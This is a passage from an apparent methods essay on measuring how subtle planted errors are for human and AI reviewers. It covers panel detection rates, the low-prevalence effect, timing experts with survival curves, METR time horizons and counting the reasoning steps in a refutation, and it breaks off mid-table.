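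Experience is only a rough guide to how well a panel will do. Some residents in the nodule experiment found more nodules than some attending radiologists. Panko cites a 1993 study in which people with more spreadsheet experience found no more errors than the rest, although they finished sooner. It would be safer to test every candidate first on a few known errors that don't appear in the main set, and choose the panel by the results.

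### How many errors the panel expects

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when a target was present in 50% of trials, 16% when it was present in 10%, and 30% when it was present in 1%. The share of a panel catching the target would have been 93% at the highest prevalence and 70% at the lowest.

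The same thing happens to trained readers. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that mammogram readers missed more of the same cancers when 1% of the cases had cancer than when 50% did. The readers also believed the 1% cases were part of their normal clinical work, while the 50% cases were obviously an experiment. That difference should have made them more careful with the 1% cases, so it is unlikely to explain why they missed more cancers there.

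Much of this effect seems to come from a change in the criterion. *How one block of trials influences the next* explains that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report one, so misses go up and false alarms usually go down. They also give up searching sooner. A change in criterion alone could have a large effect. If the panel that catches 60% of errors with 10% false alarms became so cautious that it flagged only 2% of the sound items, it would catch 30% of the errors, with d′ still at 1.5.

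A set in which half the items are flawed may therefore make errors look easier to catch than they would be in ordinary work. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, well under 1% of cases contain a target. These findings all concern images, so the size of the effect in code or prose is uncertain. The simplest precaution is to give every panel the same proportion of flawed items and to report that proportion.

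Expectations also depend on what the researcher tells people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the two-choice questions. In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, after a conversation with the system. The system's answer to one of each person's four questions was wrong.

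The participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases, or 38%, but some of the 72 may not count as catches. In 20 of them, the system had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had clicked the wrong option by mistake, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, participants had got the system to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Counting only these 40 lowers the detection rate to 21%.

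Their accuracy was 71%, which implies that they failed to accept about 18% of the system's correct answers. With the more generous count of 72 catches, d′ is about 0.6. A participant who accepted every answer would have been 75% accurate without catching any errors. When most items are sound, accuracy is a poor substitute for separate rates of catching errors and rejecting correct answers.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw the system's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. On average, the research made them more confident in the system's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a group that could earn $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have taken support for any claim in the answer as support for its conclusion. Ten other people did the research without seeing the system's answers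 and were about as accurate as the freelancers. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106, but with such a small group this may only reflect differences between individuals.

These were the system's own mistakes, not planted errors. Every participant heard the same description of the system's reliability, so the experiments can't separate the effect of that description from the effect of reading a confident answer. A panel study could separate the two effects by telling half the panel to expect one flawed item in ten and the other half one in two, then giving both halves the same material.

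Instructions can also encourage people to look for errors. In the first experiment, Recchia and colleagues had some participants read an argument for each of the two answers before talking to the system. These participants were more accurate than the others when the system was wrong, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but it is a reason to give every panel the same preparation.

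### Several reviewers looking for the same errors

A second reviewer may catch what the first one missed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared double screening, in which two people check each case, with slipping extra known targets in among the cases so that targets were less rare. Reviewers did not find more cancers with the extra targets than with double screening. A second or third reviewer adds less when all the reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

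In Panko's 1999 experiment, 60 students inspected the spreadsheet alone, then again in 20 groups of three. The groups caught 83% of the errors, compared with 63% for individuals. If the students' misses had been independent, all three members of a group would have missed an error about 5% of the time (0.37³), and the groups would have caught about 95%.

The difference could arise because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose each student had a 95% chance of catching four of the errors and a 31% chance of catching the other four. The average is still 63%. Three students working independently would catch almost all of the easy errors but only 67% of the hard ones, which gives 84% overall. Panko found that some types of error were especially hard to detect and that groups helped most with those. Misses can therefore be correlated across a whole set even if reviewers don't influence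 each other, because the same errors are hard for everyone.

The meetings contributed little. No group found an error that all its members had missed when working alone, and one group missed an error that a member had already found. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) estimates group performance without meetings. It forms every possible hypothetical group of three from students who had worked alone, and counts the errors that at least one member had corrected. The average was 81%, close to what Panko's groups achieved in person.

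Teams of software reviewers also catch fewer errors than the same number of independent reviewers would be expected to catch. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites an experiment in which individuals caught 23% of the seeded errors, the average team of three caught 44%, and even the best team caught only 63%. Three independent reviewers with a 23% chance of catching each error would have caught 54%.

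People on a reference panel should record their answers before they talk to one another. Sixty people working alone give 60 observations of each error, but only 20 if they work in groups of three. A group's detection rate also can't replace the share of individuals who catch an error, because it depends on the group's size and on how often its members miss the same errors.

Pooling reviewers' answers so that one flag is enough raises the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate. If three independent reviewers each catch 60% of errors and flag 10% of sound items, together they will flag 94% of the errors and 27% of the sound items. Requiring at least two of them to agree lowers those rates to 65% and 3%. A study that pools its reviewers has to state which rule it used, since the same three people can produce either pair of figures.

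### When graders give marks

An average mark can hide which graders noticed an error. In the data-science test from *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, seven language models each marked the sound submission and the flawed copies three times. Six of the seven planted errors barely lowered the average.

The exception was the copy with invented data, which averaged 14%. Six of the seven graders gave it zero, as the marking scheme required, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. If a zero counts as a catch, the panel share for this error is 86%. The average would be hard to interpret without the individual marks.

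It is much harder to tell which graders caught the other errors. When the paper claimed an adjustment that was missing from the model, GPT-6 Sol's mark fell from 92% to 77% and GPT-6 Luna's from 95% to 84%, so both probably caught the error. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Haiku 4.5 gave the same marks as they gave the sound version. Claude Opus 5.5's mark fell from 82% to 77%, but this drop is hard to interpret because a grader's repeated marks for the same submission differed by almost 4 points on average. Opus 5.5 also gave the copy with the unsupported causal claim 85%, three points more than the sound version.

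The marking scheme had 26 items worth 108 points, so losing a point or two for a broken table reference would hardly change the overall percentage. The graders had to comment on every item that didn't get full marks, but the published comparison uses only the marks. Counting the graders whose comments identified the planted error would give a panel share for each of the seven copies.

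## The time an expert needs to find the error

The share of a panel that catches an error depends on how much time its members have. If 12 of 20 programmers catch the binary search error within ten minutes, a few more might catch it within an hour. A researcher who records the time of each catch can get both counts from one experiment. The longer experts take to find an error, the subtler it is for people like them.

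### When the clock starts and stops

The researcher has to decide whether the time an expert spends getting to know the material counts toward the time needed to find the error. A reviewer may need an hour to learn how the rest of a program works before judging one part of it, and that hour is included if the clock starts when the reviewer first sees the material.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, left it out. They planted three defects in about 100 lines of changes to a small open-source game, and asked 28 developers and students to review the changes. The participants first learned the code by adding three features to the game themselves. The clock started when they opened the changes on GitHub, a website for sharing and reviewing code, and stopped when they wrote a comment that correctly identified a defect. Using screen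 recordings, di Biase and colleagues subtracted any breaks. If someone found a second defect in the same set of changes, they counted only the time since that person had finished with the previous one. Planting one error per item would avoid this complication.

The clock could also stop at the first suspicion. A programmer might suspect the `<` in the binary search after one minute and take another three to find a list on which the program fails. Stopping at one minute leaves out the time spent testing and writing, but it also gives short times to people who are suspicious of everything. One solution is to have experts press a button when they suspect an error and then explain it. The researcher uses the time of the button press only if the explanation is right.

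Searching, running code and reading references should usually count as working time. Almost all the time needed to catch the wrong year for Curie's prize goes on looking it up. Excluding the search would leave only a few seconds of reading, in which most readers couldn't have caught the error. It is less clear whether waiting for a slow test should count, so researchers should report how they treated such delays.

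Total working time doesn't measure how long an expert took to find the error. Code reviewers in the study by McAleese and colleagues took a median of about fifty minutes per example, but a reviewer who found the bug after five minutes may have kept looking for others.

### Experts who never find the error

Suppose five experts each have 20 minutes to find an error. Three find it, after 3, 5 and 9 minutes, and the other two miss it. The three who find it take a mean of 5.7 minutes.

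That figure excludes the two experts who had the most trouble. If the experts who took 5 and 9 minutes had also missed the error, the mean would drop to 3 minutes, so the error would look easier to find even though fewer experts had found it.

The two misses still tell us something, because we know that those experts needed more than 20 minutes, if they would ever have found the error at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The Kaplan–Meier method uses both the catches and the censored times to estimate *S*(*t*), the chance that an expert has not yet caught the error by time *t*:

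```
S(t) = the product, over every catch time up to t, of
       (1 − number of catches at that time / number still searching just before it)
```

| Minute | Experts still searching | Catches | *S* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 |

The median time to detect is the first time at which *S* is 0.5 or lower, which is 9 minutes. Another summary is the restricted mean, the average time spent searching up to the limit. It equals the area under the graph of *S*:

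```
3 × 1.0  +  2 × 0.8  +  4 × 0.6  +  11 × 0.4  =  11.4 minutes
```

Counting each miss as 20 minutes and averaging all five times gives the same answer here, but this shortcut fails if an expert leaves early. Suppose one of the two experts who missed the error was called away after six minutes. Only two experts are still searching at minute 9, when one of them finds the error, so *S* falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the restricted mean is 10.3 minutes. Treating the early departure as a catch at minute 6 would give 8.6 minutes.

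The method assumes that people who leave early would have done about as well as those who stay. That assumption is reasonable for an expert who has to answer the phone, but not for one who stops after six minutes because they've decided the material is correct. That expert has missed the error, so the researcher should record it as still undetected at minute 20.

Leaving out the reviewers who missed an error can hide most of its difficulty. Di Biase and colleagues calculated times only for reviewers who caught a defect. For the first defect, they had times for 22 of the 28 reviewers, with medians of about five minutes in both experimental groups. For the second, they had times for only 12, with medians of about four minutes in one group and six in the other. These medians make the second defect look about as easy as the first, but fewer than half the reviewers in each group had a time for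 it, so a median that included the misses would be undefined. They left the third defect out of the time analysis because only one reviewer found it.

### What the survival curve adds

The graph of *S* over time, called a survival curve, shows how long the error goes unfound. The share of experts who have found the error by time *t* is 1 − *S*(*t*), so one curve gives the panel share for every time limit up to the longest one tested.

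Two errors can have the same restricted mean and very different curves. Suppose five experts catch a second error after 10, 11, 11, 12 and 13 minutes. The restricted mean is again 11.4 minutes. But with a limit of nine minutes, 60% of the experts would have caught the first error and none the second. With a limit of 20 minutes, 60% would have caught the first and all of them the second. Perhaps the first error is easy for anyone who knows a particular fact and nearly impossible for everyone else, while the second takes about ten minutes of steady work. Which error is subtler depends on how much time the raters have.

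When three of five experts have found the error by minute 20, the 95% Wilson interval for the share who find it by then runs from 23% to 88%. Five experts are enough to show roughly whether an error takes minutes or hours to find, but too few to establish the shape of the curve.

### Time to bug in fuzzing

Software security researchers already use survival curves for planted bugs. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program many generated inputs to try to make it fail. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) built a test for fuzzers by reinserting 118 previously fixed bugs into recent versions of seven open-source programs. *The Impact of Magma* (2026) counts at least 45 papers that have used the test.

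For each bug, Magma measures how long a fuzzer takes to reach it, by making the program run the faulty line, and how long it takes to trigger it, with an input that meets the conditions for the fault. All the fuzzers reached one bug in OpenSSL, an encryption library, within about ten seconds, but they took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it. A study of human reviewers could similarly distinguish between looking at the faulty line and realising that it is wrong.

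Hazimeh and colleagues ran seven fuzzers ten times on each program, with time limits of 24 hours and seven days. Fuzzers choose inputs partly at random, so the same fuzzer can find a bug quickly in one run and miss it in the next. They used the Kaplan–Meier method to account for runs that missed a bug, and approximated each bug's difficulty by the mean time to trigger it. In the 24-hour runs, the fuzzers triggered 43 bugs in total, 19 of which took more than 20 hours on average.

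The time limit changed which fuzzer looked best. Honggfuzz triggered bugs faster than the others during the first 24 hours. In the week-long runs, MOpt-AFL triggered 11 more bugs after the first day, none of which honggfuzz ever triggered.

A bug that no fuzzer triggers is hard to interpret. Hazimeh and colleagues had a known triggering input for only 54 of the 118 bugs. The other 64 may be extremely subtle, or later changes to the program may have made them impossible to trigger, and the survival curve is flat in both cases. Timing human experts raises the same problem if some of the planted edits didn't introduce an error, so it helps to have proof of each error before timing them.

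The time also depends on how the detector searches. One bug in libpng, an image library, causes a division by zero only if the image is exactly 1,431,655,765 pixels wide and meets a few other conditions. Four of the seven fuzzers never triggered it. SymCC-AFL, which can work out inputs by solving equations taken from the program's code, triggered it fastest. Hazimeh and colleagues note that the width is easy to calculate this way, so a person who is good at algebra might also find it quickly.

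### Why a minute can mean different things

Hours are a fair unit for comparing fuzzers in Magma because every run used the same starting files, memory limit and type of processor. Even so, honggfuzz tried inputs at least three times as fast as the fuzzers based on AFL, an older program, so part of its advantage was speed. Human experts differ in many more ways, especially if they work in different fields.

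Minutes still seem like a natural common unit, because anyone can measure how long it takes to find an error in a program, a proof or a sentence about Marie Curie, and employers already pay for experts' time. Minutes may be the right measure for an editor who wants to know how much labour it takes to catch a given kind of error.

Detection times are less suitable for comparing subtlety because they include the time spent reading the material. A reader may take 30 minutes to reach a false step in a long proof and then notice it immediately. Another may spend 30 minutes on a single sentence, searching for a source that contradicts it. The times are equal, but the second error is much harder to recognise.

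The times also depend on the experts' tools, which can't be made equal across domains because using a search engine to check facts helps in a different way than running code to check a program.

There is also no common standard for who counts as an expert. A professional programmer might have written dozens of binary searches since university, or none, and most historians would have to look up the year of Curie's prize.

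### Dividing by the time to check a sound version

One possible fix is to divide the time an expert takes to find the error by the time the same expert needs to check a correct version. If an expert takes 10 minutes to check the correct binary search and 4 minutes to find the error, the ratio is 0.4. Someone who reads half as fast might take 20 minutes and 8 minutes, which gives the same ratio. Doubling the length of the material would also leave the ratio unchanged if both times doubled.

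An expert who has checked the correct version will recognise the change in the version with the error, so a researcher can't time the same person on both. The researcher could instead time each expert on other correct items of similar length and difficulty, or give the two versions to separate groups and divide one group's median time by the other's. With separate groups, differences between individuals no longer cancel out, though a large enough random sample would make them matter less.

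Checking a sound version also has no clear end, because there is no error to find and the expert has to decide when to stop. If a more cautious expert spends 30 minutes on the correct binary search and still needs four minutes to find the error in the flawed version, the ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.13. The error would look three times easier to find only because the expert checked the sound version more thoroughly.

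The ratio works especially badly across domains, because confirming that something is correct can take much more work than finding one fault. A programmer has to consider empty lists, single items, missing targets and both ends of the list before approving the binary search, but needs only one failing example to reject it. If approving it takes ten minutes and rejecting it takes two, the ratio is 0.2. For Curie's prize, the reader looks up the year and compares it with the text, which takes about a minute whether the text gives 1911 or 1910, so the ratio is 1. By this measure the factual error would be five times as subtle as the code error, but the difference comes mainly from how long it takes to approve a correct program.

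The position of the error can also distort the ratio. Suppose a mathematician reads a ten-page proof at six minutes a page and recognises a false step as soon as they reach it. The ratio is about 0.1 if the step is at the end of the first page and 1 if it is at the end of the last, even if the steps are equally easy to recognise.

Researchers can account for an error's position by varying it. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes a code review experiment with two planted defects in a change to five files. Half the participants saw one defect in the first file and the other in the last, and the rest saw the files in the opposite order. The experiment also recorded how long each file was visible on screen. Counting only the time that the faulty file is visible would exclude much of the time before the reviewer reaches it, but it could also exclude useful reading of the other files. Di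 Biase and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people who spent longer reading through all the code at the start found the defect faster once they examined the details.

Dividing by checking time is most useful for comparing similar errors in similar material, such as bugs in programs of different lengths, where it can reduce the effect of reading speed. It is less useful for comparing code with factual text, because it replaces one difference between them with another.

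### Human time as a difficulty scale for AI systems

The largest effort to use human time as a measure of difficulty comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI systems. They defined a system's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. They timed people completing tasks rather than finding errors, but their method has many of the same problems.

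METR's statistical model treats the logarithm of human time as the difficulty of a task:

```
log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)
```

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and β is how strongly success depends on human time. For METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of human time divides the system's odds of success by about 1.8. If β were zero, human time would not predict how hard a task was for the system.

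*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for very different tasks. It also notes that some tasks are quick for people but hard for AI systems, while others are slow for people but easy for AI systems.

The length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by the time humans need for it, varies a great deal between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated this length, called the time horizon, on nine existing benchmarks. For the leading systems of early 2025, the time horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were between 50 and 200 minutes or more. For tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. Newer systems have made these horizons out of date, but a gap this large shows that human time can be a poor measure of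 difficulty for an AI. Two planted errors that each take human experts five minutes to find could differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI reviewer to find.

Substitutes for human time were worse predictors of whether AI systems would succeed. METR found that the systems did only slightly worse on questions about long videos than on questions about short ones, and that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether a leading system could complete it. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the systems, doubling the task length reduced the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28 (β below 0.25).

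The human times in this comparison also came from very different people. Most times for METR's own tasks came from skilled professionals. For a set of real software problems, annotators estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself, and for another he estimated how test-takers should divide a three-hour exam. Some of the differences between domains may come from these choices.

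Even within software, difficulty may not rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ *t* in the model with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that took people 25 minutes was therefore not much harder for AI systems than one that took three minutes. An increase from 30 minutes to five hours, also about tenfold, made a much larger difference.

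Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking whether human time predicts difficulty, and whether the relationship is the same across the whole range. They cite *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US labour market, as evidence that time can be a poor predictor. A researcher with planted errors could run both checks by plotting the experts' median time on each error against the share of raters who catch it, with a separate plot for each domain.

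### Missing times for the hardest tasks

METR leaves failed attempts out of its task times and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. For catches at 3, 5 and 9 minutes, this gives 5.1 minutes, less than half the restricted mean of 11.4. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and accepts that survival analysis would give longer task times. In its comparison of domains, METR corrected for failure where it could. For the computer-use benchmark, it divided the times by the human participants' 72% success rate. In the example, dividing 5.1 by the success rate of 0.6 gives 8.5 minutes.

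When nobody completes or attempts a task, METR estimates how long it would take. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks have no valid measured time. That share is much higher for long tasks. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks thought to take eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

Measured and estimated times are both noisy. In a later analysis, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of individual timings were within a factor of about three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. By the same model, the geometric mean of four successful timings would be within a factor of about 1.6 in 80% of cases. METR also warns that the lengths of most of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time is too high.

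METR can tolerate much of this noise when it estimates how fast AI systems are improving, because its tasks range from about a second to more than a day. The times needed to find planted errors usually cover a much narrower range. If one error appears to take five minutes to find and another ten, a threefold uncertainty in each timing could easily reverse their order.

Timing more experts would help, but it is expensive, and every new domain needs its own experts. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from AI models' performance, so that researchers don't need a new human study for each benchmark. For planted errors, the models used for the predictions would have to be different from the ones under test, just as a reference panel has to be separate from the raters.

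## The reasoning steps needed to expose the error

A researcher can measure an error's subtlety by writing out the shortest argument that shows why it is wrong and counting the steps, instead of timing experts. This count is the refutation length. The argument can use anything in the text, plus background knowledge that the researcher specifies in advance.

Logicians also count reasoning steps. *Logical Complexity of Proofs* (2020) credits Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow with starting the formal study of proof length in 1979, when they asked how long the shortest proofs in propositional logic are. Propositional logic combines simple claims using words such as "and", "not" and "if", and has exact rules for what counts as a step. There are no agreed rules for counting steps in factual text, such as a sentence about Marie Curie, so the researcher has to choose some.

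### Choosing the rules

Before counting steps, the researcher has to decide what one step is, what the reader already knows, and whether looking something up is a step. For the three running examples, a step here means one calculation, one executed line of the program, or one conclusion from earlier steps. The reader knows arithmetic and Python, and knows that the program should return the position of any item in the list. The researcher counts lookups separately.

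The mathematical error then has a four-step refutation:

```
1. 6² = 36
2. 12 divides 36
3. 12 does not divide 6
4. So "if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n" is false
```

The shortest refutation of the code uses a list with a single item, such as a search for 7 in a list that contains only 7:

```
1. low = 0
2. high = 1 - 1 = 0
3. 0 < 0 is false, so the loop never starts
4. The program returns None
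5. But 7 is at position 0, so None is wrong
```

Searching for 3 in the list 3, 8, 12 also exposes the error, but it takes ten steps because the loop runs once before it stops. The refutation length is still five.

To refute the claim that Curie won the prize in 1910, the reader looks up the year, finds 1911, and concludes that the claim is wrong. That takes one lookup and one inference. A reader who already knows the year needs no lookup.

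These counts change if the researcher allows larger steps. A programmer can run the program on the one-item list instead of tracing it line by line. A mathematician might treat testing the statement on one number as a single step.

| Extra step allowed | Steps for the code | Steps for the mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 |
| Running the program on one input | 2 | 4 |
| Testing the statement on one number | 5 | 2 |
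| Both | 2 | 2 |

The code error has the longer refutation under the first set of rules but the shorter one under the second. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) proves that adding rules to a formal logic never lengthens the shortest proof, because every old proof is still available. But a new rule can shorten one refutation and leave another unchanged, which can change which of the two is longer.

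Within a single domain, the ranking of problems by the number of reasoning steps they need may be fairly stable, even when the rules for what counts as one step change. When Juran and colleagues, who generate and check logic problems for language models, let a single step do the work of two, the number of steps that every proof must contain fell by about a fifth, but the ranking of the problems stayed similar (rank correlation 0.83). Comparing code with mathematics is riskier, because a change of rules may affect the step counts in only one of them.

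### Inference steps and lookups as two numbers

It is better to report inference steps and lookups separately: 5 steps and 0 lookups for the code error, 4 and 0 for the mathematics error, and 1 and 1 for the Curie error. Adding them would give the Curie error a length of 2 and the code error a length of 5, which makes little sense because it treats a lookup as equal to one line of the program. A lookup takes seconds with a search engine, may take an afternoon in a library, and is impossible without access to sources.

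Fact-checking results also suggest that reasoning and finding evidence can become harder at different rates. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) contains about 26,000 claims that a reader can check only by combining two, three or four Wikipedia articles. One claim is that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion in a NASCAR series. To make it harder, a worker replaced his name with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", so the reader first has to identify him. Workers also negated or otherwise altered some claims so that the articles no longer supported them.

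The researchers tested people on 100 of the claims:

| Articles needed | Correct verdict, with the evidence supplied | Found exactly the right evidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.6% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 88.4% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 87.2% | 42.1% |

People judged the claims only slightly less accurately as the number of articles rose, but they found all the evidence much less often when there were four. Part of that drop is inevitable, because four articles give a reader more chances to miss something. If people find all the evidence in two articles 75% of the time, and each pair of articles is equally hard, they should find all the evidence in four about 56% of the time. The rest of the drop could be chance, because the sample is so small. Verdict accuracy also counts correct claims that people rightly accepted, so it isn't a detection rate.

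In the Carpentier example, the order of lookups matters too, because a reader can't look up the driver's car before finding out who the driver is. Two lookups that must be done in sequence are probably harder than two that can be done in either order, so a careful report would distinguish them.

### A short refutation can take a long time to find

Refutation length measures how much work it takes to follow the argument once someone has it, and finding the argument may take far longer. In 1769, Leonhard Euler proposed a conjecture which implies that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power. The refutation fits on one line:

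```
27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵
```

Checking the counterexample to Euler's conjecture takes five powers, three additions and a comparison, which is within a few steps of what it takes to refute the planted statement about 12. But Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that counterexample with a computer search in 1966, almost two centuries after Euler made the conjecture, while someone who tests the planted statement on 1, 2, 3 and so on will reach its counterexample on the sixth try.

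The number of refutations might also affect the search. The statement about 12 has infinitely many counterexamples, so there are many chances to find one. But more routes don't always help. Juran and colleagues tested two language models on logic problems, some of which had several proofs that combined the same premises in different ways. One model did worse on these problems, and they detected no effect for the other.

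### The position of the first wrong step

Benchmarks of step-by-step reasoning often record where an error occurs. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for example, labels each planted error with its step and marks the later steps that inherit it. An error's position does not determine its refutation length. If a solution contains the calculation 7 × 8 = 54, one multiplication exposes the error whether it is in step 2 or step 9.

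Position can still affect detection. In *MPBench* (2025), AI models that had to search for the correct line of reasoning generally did worse when the error came later. When they judged steps individually, position made less difference, and some models did better on later steps. Position can also affect severity. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that a wrong operator early in a solution lowered a model's final-answer accuracy by about 70%, compared with 81% for one in the last of four steps.

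The first sign of an error may also appear long after the first wrong step. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a person checking a 97-step piece of reasoning with software that shows which steps depend on which. She started from an answer that the software had marked as affected by an earlier mistake, then followed the links back to the source. Without such software, a reader might notice that a discount has raised the price and need only one step to show that the answer is wrong, but finding the faulty calculation would take longer.

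The refutation length therefore depends on whether a catch means flagging the item, locating the error or explaining it. Sometimes the final answer is correct despite errors in the reasoning, and only refuting an individual step can expose them. In an example from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the correct conclusion through 13 or more steps, but two of them introduced unsupported information and one contradicted the premises.

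### Errors of omission

A deleted sentence can't be refuted, but if it was part of a proof, the researcher can look for a case in which the remaining premises are true but the conclusion is false. For example, deleting the condition from "if 12 divides *n*², then 6 divides *n*" leaves only "6 divides *n*". This is false for *n* = 1, so the statement needs a condition.

A counterexample can't expose a deleted step if the conclusion still follows. Deleting the sentence about prime factors from the proof that 6 divides *n* makes the proof harder to follow, but there is no counterexample because the statement is true. Whether the deletion is an error depends on how much detail a proof should contain, so the researcher has to include that standard in the background.

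Detecting an omission from a scientific paper also requires an outside standard, such as a checklist of what authors must report. The inference takes only one or two steps: the checklist requires a sample size and the paper gives none, so the paper is incomplete. But the reader has to read the whole paper to establish that the sample size is missing, and the step count doesn't include that work.

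People overlook missing steps more often than other errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in an image and a short story was morally acceptable, and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 39% of the explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations, so d′ is about 0.7 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions. Some flags on the flawed explanations may not have been about the planted error.

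AI systems have similar trouble. *MAMath-Bench* (2026) tested them on five kinds of flaw in mathematical reasoning. Several systems detected nearly all the wrong or repeated steps, but even the strongest had only moderate success with missing ones. No system caught more than about a third of the redundant steps, and most caught almost none of the out-of-order steps. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), an automated proof checker made 13 mistakes, and in 10 of them it accepted a solution that left out an important step. Litvak cites an experiment in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had both the original and the edited document.

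### Errors that only several passages reveal

Sometimes two passages each look fine, and the error appears only when a reader compares them. For example, a paper's abstract might give 120 patients while a table on page nine adds up to 112. A reader who has both numbers needs only a few steps to show the error. But nothing in the abstract points to that table, and a paper with 50 numbers has 1,225 pairs to compare. The researcher can count turning to the table as a lookup, but should list it separately from lookups in outside sources, which require different tools.

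*What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* distinguishes two ways a reader can miss an inconsistency between two passages. The reader may not remember one of the passages, or may remember both but never compare them. A long gap between the passages could cause either failure.

Software researchers call defects of this kind delocalised, because the information needed to recognise them is spread through the program. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, found that many of the hardest defects to find in a code inspection experiment were delocalised. *Not Search, But Scan* (2026) applies the same idea to planting errors that are hard to find. Its instructions for altering papers require more than two small edits per error, in different paragraphs or on different pages, and favour errors that force a reader to check one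 section against another.

Spreading an error out doesn't guarantee it will be subtle. *FLAWS* filtered out errors that were too easy or otherwise unsuitable, and two groups of errors made by Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest survival rate, at 46.8%. One group was confined to the experiments and results, and the other to the literature review. The filters removed errors for several reasons, so survival is only a rough sign of subtlety.

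### How to obtain the counts

It's better to have experts write out each refutation in full than just count the steps, because a second expert can then check it and try to find a shorter one. The length of any valid refutation is an upper limit on the number of steps needed, since a shorter one may exist.

Whoever plants an error will probably count the steps in the refutation they had in mind, but a shorter one may exist. Juran and colleagues found this problem in existing logic datasets. In FLD×2, a dataset for training language models, the problems labelled as five steps long that could be solved under their rules had shortest proofs averaging about three steps. About 0.65 of a step of that gap arose because FLD×2, unlike their method, counts applying a general fact to an individual as a separate step. In another dataset, ProverQA, the official solution used more premises than it needed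 in 8% of the easy problems and 54% of the hard ones. If planted errors follow the same pattern, overcounting will be worst for the errors that researchers believe are subtlest.

Language models can write refutations more cheaply, and experts can check them. A researcher could ask several models and keep the shortest valid answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared proofs by about eight leading models on the 17 problems they had all solved, and most of the models found proofs of the same length. This agreement is reassuring, but problems that every model can solve are probably the easier ones. A very long answer may only mean that the model is stuck, and one incorrect proof ran to 2,045 lines.

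Formal proof systems give the most exact counts of reasoning steps. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) contains over 23 million logical statements written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. But a checked proof may not be the shortest. For grid puzzles from the ZebraLogic dataset, Juran's team had to stop searching for alternative proofs early in 46% of cases, so they could give only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof.

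Someone also has to translate the text into the formal language. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that even in the strictest checking scheme it surveyed, a language model wrote the formal statements whose proofs the computer verifies. If the model mistranslated the original claim, the refutation could be valid but irrelevant to that claim. Translation is straightforward for the statement about 12 but much harder for a paragraph of history.

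### Testing agreement between annotators

Two annotators may reach different step counts because one has found a shorter refutation. In that case, the researcher uses the shorter one if it is valid. If the annotators disagree about what counts as a step, the problem is in the rules, and the researcher needs to fix it before using the counts.

Suppose two people count the steps for six errors:

| | Error 1 | Error 2 | Error 3 | Error 4 | Error 5 | Error 6 |
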